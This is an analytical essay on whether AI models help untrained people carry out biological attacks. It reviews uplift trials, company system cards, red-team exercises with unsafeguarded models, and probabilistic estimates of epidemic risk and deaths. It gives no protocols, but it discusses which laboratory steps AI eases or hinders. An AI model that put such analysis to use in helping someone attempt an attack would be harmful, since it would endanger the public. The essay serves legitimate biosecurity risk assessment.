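In 2002, Martin Rees, the astronomer who wrote *Our Final Hour*, bet $1,000 that bioterror or "bioerror" would kill a million people by 2020, as Hennessy recounts in *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*. Bioerror meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The version on the Long Bets website was easier for him to win because it required a million casualties, not a million deaths. They had to result from one event within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. According to Ostertag, in *All We Have Is Each Other*, casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment. Pinker took the other side in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity.

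Much of their disagreement was about motive. Rees thinks that governments, and even terrorists with specific aims, will always hold back from biological weapons because nobody can predict where a germ will spread. His nightmare is a deranged loner with expertise who believes there are too many people on the planet and doesn't care who dies. Pinker replied that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and fewer still also have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a germ. He added that mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance tend to derail complicated plots. Of these, defection is less of an obstacle for someone working alone, and AI might let one person do without accomplices. Rees answered that even one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

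COVID-19 then far exceeded the threshold. The bet's terms excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In January 2021 most experts favoured a natural origin, which would have meant Pinker had won, but both men immediately agreed to wait for better evidence.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on how to settle their bet. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both, checked the list shortly before the deadline and found that none had said so. He expected Pinker to win on those terms, although he believed Rees had been right about the pandemic. Pinker also expected to win, but put the probability of a leak at 0.6.

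Even a proven leak would be weak support for Rees's fear of loners, because we would learn nothing from it about how many people want to cause a catastrophe. It would show that trained scientists at a state institute can cause one by accident, which is a reason for stricter laboratory safety.

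## Whether AI gives untrained people the skill

In 2024 the research organisation RAND had teams plan imaginary biological attacks. Teams with a language model did about as well as teams with only the internet, according to Lalitha Sundaram of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Most other studies from 2023 and 2024 also found that AI helped little, but their results are out of date because the models they used are several generations old.

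Today's models can supply far more biological knowledge than earlier ones, but the argument's second premise holds only if an untrained person can get good advice from a model and then carry it out by hand. Researchers have studied the advice mainly with computer-based tests. The best evidence on the hands-on work comes from one large laboratory trial.

### Tests on a computer

The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 consists of the kind of questions a virologist faces when an experiment has failed. Test-takers must pick out all the true statements from a list. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). Models have improved since then. The experts averaged about 22 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent in April 2026, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary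 of Anthropic's tests.

Those scores are for models working alone, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people using them. The study came from SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI, and its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single long task, either with AI or with only the internet. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

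Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Even the bottom of that range is a large effect. Four of the eight tests also had scores from experts who could use the internet but not AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four. This comparison may be a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

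A newsletter critique, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent with AI, so they still got most answers wrong. But these tests are hard for everyone, and the virologists scored only 22 per cent. The low accuracy matters more for an attack, because making a germ takes a long series of correct decisions, and somebody who is right one time in six will not get through it without a way of noticing mistakes.

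The models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not using the models to their full capability. Alarmists can reasonably reply that this will change as people get used to AI, or as models take over more of the work. But a novice who can't recognise a good answer on a screen is also likely to struggle in a laboratory, where the model has only what the novice thinks to describe or photograph.

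### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether AI helps novices do real laboratory work. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. Four-fifths were undergraduates. Half were studying biological sciences, about a third were in other technical fields, and the rest were in the humanities or elsewhere.

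The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Its five tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The other two were a basic liquid-handling exercise, which everyone had to pass first, and a measurement at the end.

Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and as many attempts as they wanted. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could not ask other people for help. One group of 76 used only the internet. The other group of 77 also had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before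 being assigned to a group.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group had higher success rates on most of the individual tasks. The difference was largest for growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the full group, but was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the sessions (80 per cent against 63). People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

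Only nine people finished, so the main result does not prove that AI made no difference. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead. Even if AI really doubled a novice's chance of finishing, from 6.6 per cent to about 13 per cent, a trial of this size would more likely than not have failed to show a significant difference. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

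Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in ability between participants. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 per cent probability that AI helps at all. They did this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance. Still, it is the best single estimate of how the models of mid-2025 affected novices' success in a laboratory.

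Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested a possible doubling or tripling. The trial's interval easily includes a doubling but excludes a tripling. The two results don't strictly conflict, since Anthropic's measurements may have covered different parts of the work. Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems right for the models in the trial if "large" means threefold or more.

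Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because the steps come in sequence and a small early lead can carry through to the later steps. In a model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further is between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task. For an attacker with no deadline, getting further might matter more than finishing within eight weeks.

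Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells.

Five of the novices without AI, about one in 15, learned to do the core tasks in two months from websites and videos. That rate probably wouldn't hold for a real attempt. Somebody else had paid for and stocked the laboratory, half of the participants were studying biology, and the virus was harmless, so mistakes couldn't make them ill. The trial also left out everything that comes before and after the laboratory work, including the release, which is where Aum Shinrikyo's gas attack went wrong. If the rate did hold, lack of skill would be a weaker barrier than either side tends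 to assume, and lack of interest would explain more of why attacks are rare.

### How much of the failure was bad advice

Better models might not help people much if those using AI failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, but should help if they failed because the models gave them misleading guidance. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to separate these two causes by reviewing the participants' chat records and laboratory notebooks. They and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND concentrated on DNA assembly, which begins with choices that can be made entirely on a computer.

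In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested any materials for this task had requested the right ones, but only 12 of them succeeded. The notebooks show that the other 44 failures were not simply due to poor manual skill. Many people had requested several components, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones at the bench. Some chose the right components but the wrong method.

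| Stage reached by people with AI | Number | Share of all 77 |
|---|---|---|
| In the trial | 77 | 100% |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right components | 33 | 43% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 38% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 16% |

So only 29 people started the lab work with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. That is about twice the 21 per cent implied by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues treat the 41 per cent as an upper estimate of success at the hands-on step, because nobody can know how the others would have done with a workable plan.

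By a rough calculation, good advice could have doubled the number of successes, from 12 to about 25. This assumes that all 60 people who requested materials would have used a workable plan, and that 41 per cent of them would have succeeded, the same rate as among the 29 who had one. The estimate is probably too high, since people who arrived at a good plan despite poor advice were likely to be more able than the rest. And 17 of those 29 still failed, so a lack of practical skill or time remained a serious obstacle.

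Finishing this task was also the only one of the 22 steps where the AI group fell behind the internet group, which is consistent with the models having hindered people there. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to request the right things.

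According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This is good evidence that a trial with current models would find more uplift in this task. It is weaker evidence of uplift in completing all three core tasks, because a person who assembles the DNA correctly still has to do the rest. A new trial could settle the matter, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues were still discussing one as future work. Putting the old questions to new models can't settle it, because a novice who gets a better answer goes on to ask different questions.

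### Whether tacit knowledge protects anyone

Both sides in the debate over tacit knowledge agree that written instructions leave out a lot. They disagree about how long a determined beginner would take to learn the rest and how much of it an attacker needs.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this barrier is weak. They and their co-authors at SecureBio have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. In their view, people use the term “tacit knowledge” for very different skills. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure in the right order, or to spot common faults, takes weeks to months. Only the hardest skills, such as working out why an experiment has failed in a way that nobody has documented, take years to learn.

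Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. They add that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, that about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer organisms, and that some teenagers grow gene-edited bacteria at home. These examples show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of the people in them had teachers, which a lone novice by definition does not have.

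Sundaram is more sceptical. Attackers cannot simply design a weapon on a computer, because they have to test it repeatedly in the real world, and Sundaram calls the move to the physical world "a significant pinch point". The US National Academies similarly found in a March 2025 report that AI design tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a digital design into a physical product. They also judged that the tools of the time could not create new viruses, but this is already out of date, since trained scientists have now used AI to help produce some.

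The Active Site trial offers some support to each side. More than half of the people without AI learned to keep cells growing, which takes care and clean technique, and they did so within weeks, as Jia and colleagues would predict. Beginners could learn each skill, but hardly anyone managed all three core tasks in time. Some of those who fell short might have succeeded with another few months.

The clearest benefit of AI in the trial was in growing cells, where people could ask for step-by-step instructions. It did worst in the DNA task, which depended heavily on analysis. This contradicts the usual expectation that a chatbot would help most with work done on a computer and least with work done by hand. It also gives some support to Amodei's comparison of AI with an expert on a support line, although the AI of mid-2025 was often wrong.

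Expert judgement is harder to pass on, and current models lack much of it themselves. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real experiments in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what to do next. Across 20 decisions, the best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents were good at interpreting earlier results but bad at choosing the next experiment. Their responses to a one-sentence hint showed that they often had the relevant knowledge.

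Trained biologists can supply that kind of hint and novices usually can't, so on this evidence AI should help trained biologists more when something unexpected goes wrong. Even well-documented procedures fail for odd reasons, though a novice following one may still seldom need such judgement, as Jia and colleagues believe. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks built around the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations that fill ordinary laboratory work, on the grounds that tests based on published figures can miss them.

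Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that professional scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. If people with years of training get limited help there, it would be surprising if AI alone turned most beginners into competent virologists.

Sundaram notes that biologists are trying to standardise and automate their work, for reasons such as safety and reproducibility, and that this could reduce the need for hands-on skill. A lone actor also lacks what Jia and colleagues call communal knowledge, which is spread across a team. AI might supply some of this knowledge, but the laboratory trial would have captured only part of that effect, because its participants all had the same short set of tasks.

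### What the companies now say

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, which describes its abilities and the safety tests they ran. OpenAI's cards include a rating for biological and chemical capability. A rating of High means, roughly, that a model might give novices meaningful help in making a known kind of weapon. OpenAI gave this rating to ChatGPT agent in 2025 and to all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, according to that family's card. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gave it to both GPT-6.2 models in November 2026.

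These ratings do not measure uplift. When OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent as High, it wrote that it was taking a precaution and did not have "definitive evidence" of meaningful help. A company that waited for laboratory proof before rating a model High would release models for a year or more before it had any. But the repeated ratings are not independent evidence that novices can now do the work, since a cautious company would give them whether or not novices could.

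In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the person could not find elsewhere. The following month, in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the models could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but could not replace rare experts. Many novices lack that background, so the people Anthropic describes are closer to the science students in the Active Site trial than to Amodei's disturbed loner with no training.

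Outside evaluators broadly agree that the models are very capable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in 2025 that the best models had outperformed scientists with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory problems. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a newest-generation model that remains highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. Capability may therefore be growing more slowly in late 2026 than it did in 2025, or the tests may no longer capture what is improving.

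Companies have also run trials with trained biologists. In Anthropic's virology trial of April 2026, people using Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their plans, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol, according to *Section 2*. People using the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, fewer than those using its successor, so differences of about one error between models may be noise. In a separate trial of catastrophic scenarios, Anthropic found no plan that was both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed.

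Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a newer exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations. Participants had 16 hours to complete a demanding research task. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days to reproduce work done with Opus 5.5. Since 16 hours is about two working days, the model would have made the work roughly seven times faster.

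Speed is a form of uplift, especially for one person trying to do a team's work. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the plans, such as overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work. Graders also estimated the time saved. Anthropic would have firmer evidence if it had timed a comparison group doing the same tasks without AI.

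Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 does not reach the company's next danger threshold for biology, but asks what result would have reached it. The question is fair, because if scores rise a little with every model and nobody has said in advance which score would be alarming, each release can look like a small step from the last. Mowshowitz doubts that this way of testing would catch a sudden change before it happened.

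OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests for its High rating from those for Critical, the level above. In one of the additional exercises that Turner highlights in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialised knowledge who was looking for dangerous ideas. They found the model weak at combining known concepts into creative or new threats. This is reassuring about new kinds of weapon, but less so about lone actors in general, who could do enormous harm with an old idea if they were able to carry it out.

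In another exercise on the card, Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms. The model had to operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data with no further guidance. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for concern. If models become good at this, a novice's clumsiness will matter much less, and the Active Site trial will be a poor guide to the risk. However, the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, and a lone actor would still need access to one.

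## Estimates of how likely an attack is and how many it would kill

The Active Site trial measured how many novices could do some of the laboratory work, but it could not show how many epidemics would follow if more of them succeeded. As *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out, access to knowledge is "only one part of a biorisk chain". Estimating deaths from a test result requires estimates of the other parts too, and several of them have hardly any data.

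In a study for GovAI, Righetti attempts this for lone actors. The study defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people, a lower threshold than the 100,000 that most forecasters use.

### From a test result to a yearly risk

Righetti multiplies six factors:

1. the number of people with a given education and enough money
2. the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
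3. the share of those who would get past the practical obstacles without being caught
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
6. the number of people the epidemic would kill

The study then examines what would change if AI passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who succeed in making a virus within three months from 1 per cent to 11 per cent. In the second, security experts score the attack plans that graduates write with AI at 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". Teams using only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.

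The table gives Righetti's central figures for the first four factors. Where there are two numbers, the first is for today and the second for a world in which AI has passed both tests. The last row is the product of the figures in each column.

| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
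| Could make a virus | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Would not be stopped | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
| Releases per 1,000 years | 6, then 12 | 1.6, then 34 | 0.5, then 10 |

Together, the three groups account for about 8 releases per thousand years today and 56 with AI. Righetti gives each release a 20 per cent chance of becoming an epidemic, which makes the yearly chance of an epidemic about 0.16 per cent today and 1.1 per cent with AI. Righetti's published results, 0.15 and 1.05 per cent, differ slightly because they come from simulations that draw each factor from a range.

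On these figures, trained biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk today, but only a fifth of it once AI has passed the tests. Most of the new risk comes from science graduates, who are far more numerous. Part of the increase depends on Righetti's guess that AI coaching would double attempts by people without biology doctorates. Without that doubling, the yearly chance with AI would be about 0.7 per cent.

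The third factor stays the same even though AI helps with planning in this scenario. People who can make a virus without AI are probably unusually capable, so they should also be good at avoiding detection. Those who need AI would be less capable on average, and Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly makes up for this.

The second factor depends on persistence as well as skill. Righetti estimates that of the people who would work on such a project for a month, about a third would last three months and 8 per cent would last a year. Survey answers imply that most of the science graduates who could succeed today would last a year. AI would therefore have to help people who now give up after three to six months, which Righetti considers demanding.

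In the Active Site trial, people with AI finished the core tasks no more often than people without it, so the mid-2025 models appear not to have passed the first test. Newer models might pass, but showing that would take a new trial. The 1 per cent a year is therefore an estimate for a hypothetical AI system, and it leaves out any safeguards that companies or governments might add.

Righetti includes a worse case, in which AI can also help find a new virus capable of causing a pandemic. The yearly chance rises only to 1.3 per cent, but the median estimate of deaths rises to about 50,000 a year because the epidemics would be deadlier.

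### Thirty years of small risks

If the risk stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one epidemic in 30 years is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26 per cent. At 0.15 per cent a year, it is 4 per cent. Many people would find a one-in-four chance within a working life harder to ignore than a risk of 1 per cent a year.

Righetti's uncertainty also looks much greater over 30 years. The 90 per cent range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI runs from 0.15 to 12.75 per cent. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one epidemic in 30 years would be between 4 and 98 per cent. A constant risk is a simplification, since both AI and the defences against outbreaks will change.

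For comparison, Righetti told the study's reviewers that the yearly chance of a pandemic killing 100,000 people is about 5 per cent, and the chance of one the size of COVID-19 is about 1 per cent. So even with AI that passes both tests, lone actors would probably cause fewer epidemics than occur naturally.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1 per cent without AI and 0.6 per cent with it. A yearly chance of 0.6 per cent comes to about 17 per cent over 30 years. Some reviewers disagreed so strongly about individual factors that their 90 per cent ranges did not overlap. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's figures, so their broad agreement with the results is weak confirmation.

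### Why the median misleads

Righetti's main estimate is that AI would raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90 per cent range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the higher figure. At $8.75 million per life, a US government figure, the extra 12,000 deaths would be a loss of about $100 billion a year. The reviewers' median estimate was lower, at 8,000 deaths a year with AI.

All of these are medians. Righetti is unsure of the true expected number of deaths, and thinks it is as likely to be above 14,000 as below. Comparing expected deaths requires the mean, which gives full weight to the very high possibilities. In an example Righetti gave the reviewers, an epidemic has a 50 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40 per cent chance of killing 100,000 and a 10 per cent chance of killing 10 million. The mean is just over a million deaths, even though there is a 90 per cent chance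 that the epidemic kills no more than 100,000.

Righetti does not report a mean, but the published range allows a rough calculation. Suppose that the uncertainty is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the number of deaths follows a bell curve. Righetti uses this shape for several of the factors. The mean is then

median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ measures how wide the bell curve is. Ninety per cent of a bell curve lies within 1.645σ of its centre, so the 90 per cent range is 3.29σ wide on the logarithmic scale. The calculation has three steps:

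1. The top of the range divided by the bottom is 305,000 / 1,200, or about 254. The natural logarithm of 254 is 5.54.
2. Dividing 5.54 by 3.29 gives a σ of about 1.68.
3. e^(1.68²/2) is about 4.1, and 14,000 × 4.1 is about 58,000 deaths a year.

The range is not quite symmetrical around the median, so the estimated mean depends on which half one uses. The lower half gives a mean of about 43,000 deaths a year and the upper half about 81,000. A fair summary is 40,000 to 80,000, or three to six times the headline figure.

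A second calculation gives a similar answer. Righetti's median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic is 1.05 per cent, which the same formula converts to a mean of about 2.6 per cent. Righetti expects an epidemic to kill 2.5 million people on average, so the expected toll is about 65,000 deaths a year.

Calculated the same way, the mean for today's risk is about 8,000 deaths a year. AI that passed both tests would therefore add roughly 50,000 expected deaths a year, about four times the 12,000 estimated from the medians.

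The reviewers' and Righetti's mean estimates are closer than their medians are. The reviewers' median was lower, but their range was wider, from 550 to 250,000 deaths a year, and the formula gives them a mean of about 45,000, compared with 58,000 for Righetti. The reviewers' mean is approximate because their range combines the answers of 11 people.

But the mean also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on extreme possibilities that nobody has good evidence about. With a σ of 1.68, about half of it comes from the worst 5 per cent of possibilities, in which expected deaths exceed 305,000 a year. A 12 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million would give roughly that figure. Small changes to the assumptions about such possibilities would move the mean a long way. If the yearly chance really were 12 per cent, the chance of getting through ten years without an epidemic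 would be only 28 per cent, so a decade without one after AI passed the tests would be a good reason to lower the estimate.

### How deadly epidemics can be

The mean also depends on the size of the largest epidemics. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million because a few enormous epidemics account for most of the deaths.

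Cirillo and Taleb argue that the sizes follow a power law, at least among the larger epidemics. Under a power law, the chance that an epidemic kills at least x people is proportional to

x^(−α)

A smaller α means a heavier tail. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate implies an α of about 0.6, so epidemics ten times as deadly are only about four times as rare. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds more to the average than the one before. When α is below 1, the theoretical mean is infinite, but the real mean must be finite because no epidemic can kill more people than there are. After allowing for this limit, Cirillo and Taleb put the true mean at about 7 million deaths per epidemic. They consider the simple average of 4.9 million too low because 72 epidemics are too few to include the worst that could happen.

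*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the same data and found the evidence for a power law inconclusive. A lognormal distribution fits almost as well and gives the most extreme epidemics a lower probability. But a lognormal distribution can also have a mean far above its median, so the median may still be a poor guide to expected deaths.

*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) concludes that, for pandemics, it makes "no sense to forecast a single point". That is good advice against quoting 14,000 deaths without the range, but it is less helpful to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, because any budget implies some estimate of the average death toll.

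Righetti draws on several studies of natural epidemics, including one by Marani and colleagues, who found that epidemics since 1600 also follow a power law. Most of the sources imply that an average epidemic kills between 1 million and 4.5 million people. Epidemics that kill more than 100 million almost never happen, but they account for more than half of this average. Without them, it falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

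Righetti's range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths implies that epidemics rarely kill more than 100 million people. A lognormal distribution with that range gives an epidemic only about a one-in-2,000 chance of doing so. In Cirillo and Taleb's list, the deadliest 1% of epidemics killed about 137 million or more.

There are good reasons to expect fewer deaths now than in the past. Medicine has improved, and a virus that a lone actor can make may not be especially deadly. The forecasters Righetti consulted also thought a man-made epidemic on that scale was much less likely than the historical data suggest. But an attacker would be trying to kill people, which makes the mildest outcomes less likely. Natural epidemics provide the best data available, but they are only a rough guide to deliberate ones.

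Deaths from terrorism are uneven too. In the attack records that Righetti cites, only a quarter of attacks in Europe and about a tenth of those in the United States killed anyone. Biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. If rare, very deadly attacks account for most of the long-run average, most short records will contain none of them, so one would probably see only nine deaths in half a century even if that average were thousands a year.

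### What forecasters expect

Righetti's model builds the risk up from its parts, but people can also estimate the overall figure directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a troubleshooting test on which AI has since beaten most specialists.

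These figures include laboratory accidents and attacks by states, so they are not estimates of the risk from lone actors. Someone who thinks COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory could give a high estimate without expecting any terrorist to succeed.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If the experts meant their answers literally, the risk was already 1.5 per cent a year by then.

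A second survey casts doubt on that reading. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after Active Site approached the institute in August 2025. By then o3 had passed the threshold, yet the median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The two surveys had different samples, and the second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should if anything have raised the estimates. People may be alarmed by the idea of AI passing a test, then decide once it has passed that the test proved less than they had thought. They could be right, or they could be getting used to the danger.

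The first survey has another odd result. The experts' median estimate was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus, slightly below the 1.5 per cent for a good score on a written test, though the former would surely be more dangerous. The difference is small, but it suggests that the experts were expressing a general level of concern more than calculating carefully for each case.

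Parry and colleagues also asked people to predict the results of the Active Site trial before they knew them.

| Group finishing the core tasks | All forecasters | Superforecasters | Virologists | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 8% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 16% | 40% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn. All the groups expected AI to help, and the median forecast for people with AI was about five times too high.

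Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, a modest change given that they had just learned AI helped novices far less than they had expected. They may never have thought novices accounted for much of the risk, which would fit Righetti's estimate that most of today's risk from lone actors comes from trained biologists. They may also have expected better models to give novices that help by 2028, although their median forecast for a repeat of the trial in 2030 was that only 11 per cent of people with AI would finish.

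The forecasters said their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7 per cent if a new trial found that 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI, against 5 per cent without it. By their estimate, this fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the total risk. In Righetti's model, an elevenfold increase in science graduates' success, together with the other changes, multiplies the risk from lone actors by seven. These results are compatible because the forecasters' total includes risks from accidents and states, which better help for novices would hardly affect.

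### How far to trust the numbers

The estimates put today's risk at between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent a year, but their similarity is not strong evidence that they are accurate, because they are not independent. Righetti used the 2025 survey as evidence for several factors in the model and recruited the five superforecasters from the survey's participants. The estimates also measure different things. Righetti's figure leaves out accidents and attacks by states, which should make it much lower than the surveys' figures, but it counts smaller epidemics, which should make it higher.

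The medians also don't show how much forecasters disagreed. In the second survey, a quarter of them put the risk for 2028 at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, a difference of at least 200-fold. The answers were closer together in the follow-up, after people had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. People may have moved partly because they learned something and partly because they were reluctant to stand out.

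Experts and superforecasters disagree even more about the worst outcomes. Williams reports on a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely a natural or engineered germ was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.012 per cent, while the biorisk experts' was about 1 per cent, more than 80 times as high. But only seven of the experts answered the final survey, and the institute had recruited partly among people already worried about extinction. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions resolved within months or a few years, and nobody knows whether they can forecast as well over the rest of the century.

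The forecasters' record on AI and biology is short and mixed. They underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Correcting the first mistake would raise their estimate of the risk, while correcting the second would lower it. They seem to have expected test scores and practical help to rise together, but the scores rose first.

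Models with many factors also have a known bias. If people give each step a modest probability and multiply, the result can be far too low, because someone who has managed the first hard step is more likely than average to manage the next. Righetti warned the reviewers about this and adjusted for it by judgement, since there is no data on how closely the steps are linked.

Links between the factors can matter more than any single factor. When Righetti raised only the share of science graduates who could make a virus, to 10 per cent, median expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. Raising only their willingness to attempt an attack, to one in a million, gave a figure below 33,000. Making both changes pushed it above 100,000. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether making an attack easier also makes people more willing to attempt one, which laboratory trials cannot test.

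Willingness to try is the weakest factor in the model. Righetti estimates that between 0.03 and 3 in every million trained biologists would try each year. For comparison, Righetti puts publicly known plots by Americans to kill their president at around 0.1 per million people a year. Some survey answers for trained biologists were as high as 100 per million, which Righetti thought unreasonable. The historical record supports that judgement, because at that rate the model's roughly 20,000 capable biologists would release a virus about twice a year.

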